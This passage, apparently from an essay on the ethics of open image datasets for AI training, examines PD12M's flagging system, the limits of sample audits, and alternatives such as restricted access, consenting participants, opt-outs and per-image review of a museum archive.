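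Stabilization means keeping the dataset similar enough for researchers to compare models while its contents change. Spawning replaces a flagged image with a similar one from about 25 million others, matched on content, appearance, size and attractiveness score. The closest match may have the same problem as the flagged image. If somebody flags a picture of a child in a hospital bed, the program may well suggest another, so a person needs to check the replacement.

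Spawning can make these swaps because it stores the images itself, about 30 terabytes with their captions, instead of only publishing links. After researchers found abuse material in LAION-5B, Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* described how hard it is to clean an open dataset when no central body hosts the data. Spawning has one main copy of PD12M to correct, and museums don't have to pay for millions of downloads from their servers. Storing the images has the same drawback as Yahoo's stored copies of Flickr photographs. If a museum takes down a picture at the sitter's request, PD12M still has it until somebody tells Spawning.

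Each item on Source.Plus has its own changelog, which Spawning can use to write summaries that tell users what has changed in new versions.

### Why checks before release miss rare faults

Spawning's staff looked at just over 0.1 per cent of PD12M by hand. Suppose they had looked at exactly 12,400 images, chosen at random, and that 124 of the 12.4 million images had a serious fault, such as a readable medical record. One image in 100,000 is then faulty, and each image they check has a 0.99999 chance of being fine. The chance that all of them are fine is

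0.99999^12,400 ≈ 0.88

so the check would miss the problem entirely about 88 per cent of the time.

Even if the team found no faults in the 12,400 images it checked, it could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the full dataset of 12.4 million contained no more than about 3,000 faulty images. If a proportion *p* of the images is faulty, the chance of finding no faults in 12,400 is (1 − *p*)^12,400. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3 ÷ 12,400, or 0.024 per cent, which is about 3,000 images in 12.4 million.

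Someone would have to look at about 300,000 images to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 124. At five seconds each, that would take more than 400 hours. But 1,000 users can look at that many without much effort if each browses 300 random images. This difference is the case for public audits, and it also explains why faults tend to surface after people have made copies. PD12M passed 4,000 downloads in about a week.

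Spawning's team concentrated on edge cases and on images whose copyright status might be wrong, rather than checking a simple random sample. It therefore probably found copyright errors faster than this calculation implies, but it may have done worse than a random check at finding privacy problems in ordinary-looking photographs.

The calculation also holds only if whoever sees a fault recognises it. A stranger browsing PD12M would notice a medical record but might see nothing wrong with a portrait that the sitter had begged the photographer not to publish.

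### Where the flags stop working

Search tools help auditors, but they also help people who are looking for someone. A man who is stalking a woman can upload her photograph to see whether it is in the dataset, just as she can. An ordinary image search limits the danger because it looks for similar pictures and doesn't match faces, but the searchable titles and descriptions may contain her name.

A flag also changes only the copy Spawning controls. As with the withdrawn face datasets, it does not affect earlier downloads or models already trained on them. Other organisations may also publish their own versions. Intelligent Internet's *pd12m*, on Hugging Face, appears to derive from Spawning's dataset but has a different licence, Apache 2.0. If it does derive from PD12M, Intelligent Internet would have to notice each correction and repeat it.

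Common Crawl's web archive supplied LAION-5B and CommonPool. Many people who used its data did not know about the legal opt-out requests it had received, so it published a full list of them (Common Crawl, 2025).

Publicising a correction can itself cause harm. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes the repair of some widely used collections of tobacco-company documents that became public through lawsuits. The documents contained the Social Security numbers, birth dates and home addresses of employees, job applicants and people who had written to the companies. The team removed these details and made the cleaned version the default, but the originals are still available elsewhere. It therefore decided not to publish the locations of the details, which a thief could use to find them in the originals. Similarly, if a public changelog records that a particular image was removed because it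 showed someone's medical record, anyone with an old copy of the dataset can find that image.

A mislabelled photograph on Wikimedia Commons could also pass every check Spawning describes if no moderator notices it within two weeks. For example, somebody might upload a friend's portrait, falsely claim to have taken it and mark it CC0. Spawning's launch announcement says that PD12M includes only content with "known provenance" and unambiguous rights. But the paper's legal notice says that the makers can't guarantee the status of any single work, and it advises organisations to do their own checks.

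### Has anyone used the system?

There is little public evidence that flags have changed PD12M. Spawning's paper and launch posts date from around the release and give no count of flagged or replaced images. As of June 2026, Spawning's Hugging Face page listed the dataset's last update as 9 January 2025. Replacing an image would normally require a new caption, which would change the published list, so flags have probably changed little or nothing in that list since then. This may be because users found few problems or because few users looked.

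The changelogs also seem to be separate from the download. A file list from around early 2025 for Spawning's *PD12M* on Hugging Face includes a datasheet and tutorials but no changelog, so people who downloaded it there would have to know to look on Source.Plus. On Amazon's open data registry, where anyone can get the images without an account, Spawning promises to adjust the data when it discovers infringing works or captions or gets better information about a picture's origin, but it doesn't list privacy as a reason.

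None of this shows whether Source.Plus still accepts flags. The system depends on one company continuing to pay reviewers, and that company's plans have been delayed before. It was already training an image generator in late 2024, but the generator was not among the public models on its Hugging Face page in June 2026.

Open Future's *PD12M* (2024) praised the dataset's governance and its "exemplary level of transparency" about sources. The dataset deserves the praise for transparency. But the think tank published the piece four days after the paper's date, before anyone could know whether flagging would work, and said that the release built on Open Future's own ideas.

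### The same assumption in 2026

In May 2026 a team led by Stanford University released GPIC, the dataset with the plaque in its captions. It has about 101 million images, drawn from a pool in which 87.7 per cent of the images were on Flickr. The team accepted pictures that were CC BY, CC0, in the public domain or marked as having no known restrictions. Justin Wong's photograph of Alison Chang had a CC BY licence, so it would have met these copyright criteria.

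Chandrasegaran and colleagues cite the licence as "a clear legal basis for redistribution and use" of every image. They ran a safety filter that removed about 0.35 per cent of the pool, and they replaced the original descriptions partly to avoid publishing personal details. But they don't describe checking whether the people pictured had agreed, or any procedure for removing a picture on request.

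Removing an image would also conflict with the team's aim of a benchmark that "cannot change over time", which is why they publish it as frozen files. They also leave out the images' web addresses, so a photographer can't search for a picture by its address, though each record keeps the photographer's credit. PD12M's matched replacements would be a reasonable compromise. Swapping a few hundred images out of 100 million would hardly affect a comparison between two models, provided the team published a new version number.

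### Restricted access

Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative restricted access to its dataset of public-domain books. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset, which contains 983,004 books from Harvard Library, or 242 billion tokens of text. To download it, users had to supply contact details and accept terms that included a ban on commercial use. The terms also banned redistribution, according to Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* (2025). Harvard held back the page scans at first but offered to share them with researchers and libraries.

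The team said the restrictions were meant to build a community of users, and called them "minor friction". They also solve a problem with openly licensed photographs, whose publishers may not know who has copies. Harvard has a record of who downloaded the books, or at least who they claimed to be, so it can contact those people if it finds someone's private information in a book.

The drawback is that a company can't use public-domain books. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) advises against putting restrictive terms on public-domain data, and says that makers should set terms of use only if they can enforce them. Greg Leppert contributed to both papers, so close collaborators apparently haven't settled whether to restrict such data.

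The restrictions leave the books unchanged. About 60 per cent of Harvard's collection dates from 1820 to 1920, so most of the people in it are dead, and offensive content is the likelier problem. The team warns about racism, sexism and colonial attitudes, but a contact form doesn't address them. Restricted access would suit a collection of 1980s photographs better than Harvard's Victorian books.

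### Pictures without people and people who agreed

In 2021 Yuki Asano and colleagues at the University of Oxford released PASS, a set of about 1.4 million photographs with no people in them. They took CC BY pictures from YFCC100M and removed any that showed a person, first with software and then with human checkers. Models first trained on PASS did about as well on many later tasks as models first trained on ImageNet, even at working out people's poses. Much of what a model learns early on, such as edges, textures and shapes, doesn't depend on seeing people.

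Leaving people out of the images is the cleanest solution to the consent problem when it works, because no one is pictured whose consent is needed. But the model in the pose test still needed pictures of people for its later training, and developers can't test face recognition without faces. The photographers' names also stay in the records, because CC BY requires credit.

Sony AI released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in 2025. It has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The participants agreed to take part, were paid and can withdraw. The team removed bystanders who hadn't agreed. Several team members had called for informed consent two years earlier, so FHIBE is a useful test of whether their proposals are practical.

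They are practical for a dataset of this size and purpose. FHIBE is meant to test whether software works equally well for different people, and 1,981 carefully chosen people can be enough for that. But MegaFace has about 340 times as many identities, and PD12M has about 1,200 times as many images. Nobody has shown that a developer could collect a training set of that size in the same way, and it would probably cost too much.

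### Opt-outs and ethics review

An opt-out takes a dataset maker much less work than asking for consent. *EmoScene* (2026), an image dataset about emotion, plans to let people submit a picture or its web address and to remove any matches from future releases. Matching the picture itself is useful because it can find a copy from a different website. But the opt-out, like NVIDIA's for FFHQ, helps only people who know about the dataset.

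Opt-outs work best when people can easily prove that the material is theirs. The Stack, a large collection of code, lets programmers remove their work and uses their GitHub accounts to check who they are. A person in someone else's photograph has no account connected with it, so they might have to prove their identity by sending the dataset's makers another picture of their face.

Ethics review could force makers to justify a dataset before they build it, as Prabhu and Birhane wanted. It takes time, and it achieves little if a board decides that work on public web data doesn't involve human subjects, as the board for the CommonPool audit did.

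| Approach | What it fixes | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging and replacement | Faults that users find in the main copy | Storage and paid reviewers | Old copies and trained models |
| Restricted access | The maker knows who has copies | Lawful uses of public-domain work | The content, and users who lie |
| Pictures without people | Consent to the use of faces | Tasks that need people | Photographers' names, other harmful content |
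| Paid, consenting participants | Consent | Money, time and size | Copies that remain after withdrawal |
| Opt-out | Objections from people who know about the dataset | A changing dataset | Everyone who doesn't know |
| Ethics review | Plans that nobody has had to justify | Delay | Projects that boards decline to review |

A maker could combine these approaches by training mostly on pictures without people, testing on a small consenting group, and requiring registration for both. This would leave far fewer strangers to find and notify.

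### What published guidance asks about personal data

The best-practice paper by Baack and colleagues came out of a June 2024 meeting of 30 researchers and practitioners, organised by Mozilla and the research group EleutherAI. They treat personal data as separate from copyright, listing privacy law and intellectual property as different areas of compliance, and warn that something can be legal without being ethical. They tell dataset makers to avoid collecting highly sensitive data such as phone numbers and health information, to let people request removal, and to make it easy for non-specialists to check whether their data is included.

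But these recommendations take up only a few lines, and the paper's scale of openness doesn't include them. A dataset reaches the top tier if it is openly licensed, downloadable and well documented, however much personal data it contains. The paper's examples of this tier are Common Corpus and the Common Pile, whose filters for personal data target only a few kinds of identifier.

The paper acknowledges two difficulties. Letting people opt out at any time conflicts with keeping a dataset unchanged, and old versions often stay online after a maker removes something harmful. The paper lists the second problem as an open question, and it remains unresolved for PD12M too.

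The AI Act requires model developers to summarise their training data. The European Commission's template for this summary, published in July 2025, covers the names of the main public datasets they used, what they collected from the web, and whether they used data from their own customers. It also covers how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. The question about customer data partly concerns personal data, but the template has no separate question about personal data in public datasets or whether the people in them consented, which are matters the GDPR covers.

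The summary could still help with old copies. If a developer names PD12M as a source, people who find their picture in that dataset know at least one company to contact. The duty to write a summary falls on model developers, not on people who only publish a dataset.

### Reviewing one photo archive

Suppose a town museum has 40,000 photographs that the local newspaper took or bought between 1930 and 1985. The newspaper gave the museum its copyright, and the museum has put the whole archive online under CC0. A developer wants the pictures to train an image generator. A reviewer could fill in four separate fields for each one:

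1. **Copyright.** Record who applied the label and why they had the right to. Some prints have a press agency's stamp on the back, which suggests that the newspaper bought a copy and never owned the rights, so the museum had nothing to waive.
2. **Consent.** Record whether the recognisable people agreed, refused or never heard about it, and what use they agreed to. For most of this archive the entry will be "never asked". That isn't a refusal, but it prevents anyone from reading the CC0 tag as agreement.
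3. **Personal data.** Record whether anyone recognisable could still be alive, and what the caption, the file name and any writing in the picture reveal. A baby photographed in 1930 would be about 96 in 2026, so no picture in this archive is old enough to skip this check.
4. **Harm.** Record violence, humiliation, nudity or racist imagery, whatever the picture's age or copyright status.

The reviewer then decides whether the picture suits this particular use. If nobody asked the people in it, the developer has to give another reason for using it, and the reviewer writes that down too. Four of the photographs might come out like this:

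| Photograph | Copyright | Consent | Personal data | Harm | Decision for the image generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty high street, 1958 | Newspaper's own, CC0 | Not needed | None found | None found | Include |
| School class, 1974 | Newspaper's own, CC0 | Never asked | Names in the caption; the pupils are now about 60 | Could help strangers trace them | Leave out |
| Carnival float with white performers in blackface, 1935 | Newspaper's own, CC0 | Never asked | No names; a child in the crowd may be alive | Racist imagery | Leave out, but keep for historians with a note |
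| New bridge from the air, 1966 | Press agency stamp | Not needed | None found | None found | Leave out unless the agency agrees |

A single "safe to use" checkbox would lose most of this information. The bridge and the school class are both excluded from the dataset, but the agency's permission would solve the problem only for the bridge. A historian with a different purpose could reasonably use the carnival picture without repeating the whole review.

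At 30 seconds a picture, reviewing the archive would take one person about 330 hours, or roughly two months of full-time work, and reviewing PD12M would take more than 50 years. It would therefore make more sense for each museum to review its own pictures once and attach the four fields, so every later developer gets them. Museum staff may also recognise a local family or know that a picture once caused distress, which a reviewer at a distant company couldn't.

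The reviewer will still make mistakes. If 25,000 photographs pass and a second person checks 3,000 of them at random without finding a fault, the 95 per cent confidence limit still allows for about 25 faulty ones in the whole set. So the museum should number its versions, record who downloads them and provide a contact address. If a woman from the 1974 class finds that a second picture of her slipped through, the museum can remove it and write to everyone who downloaded the old version. It can ask them to delete their copies, but CC0 alone doesn't oblige them to, so the museum can require deletion only if they accepted terms to that effect when they downloaded the archive.
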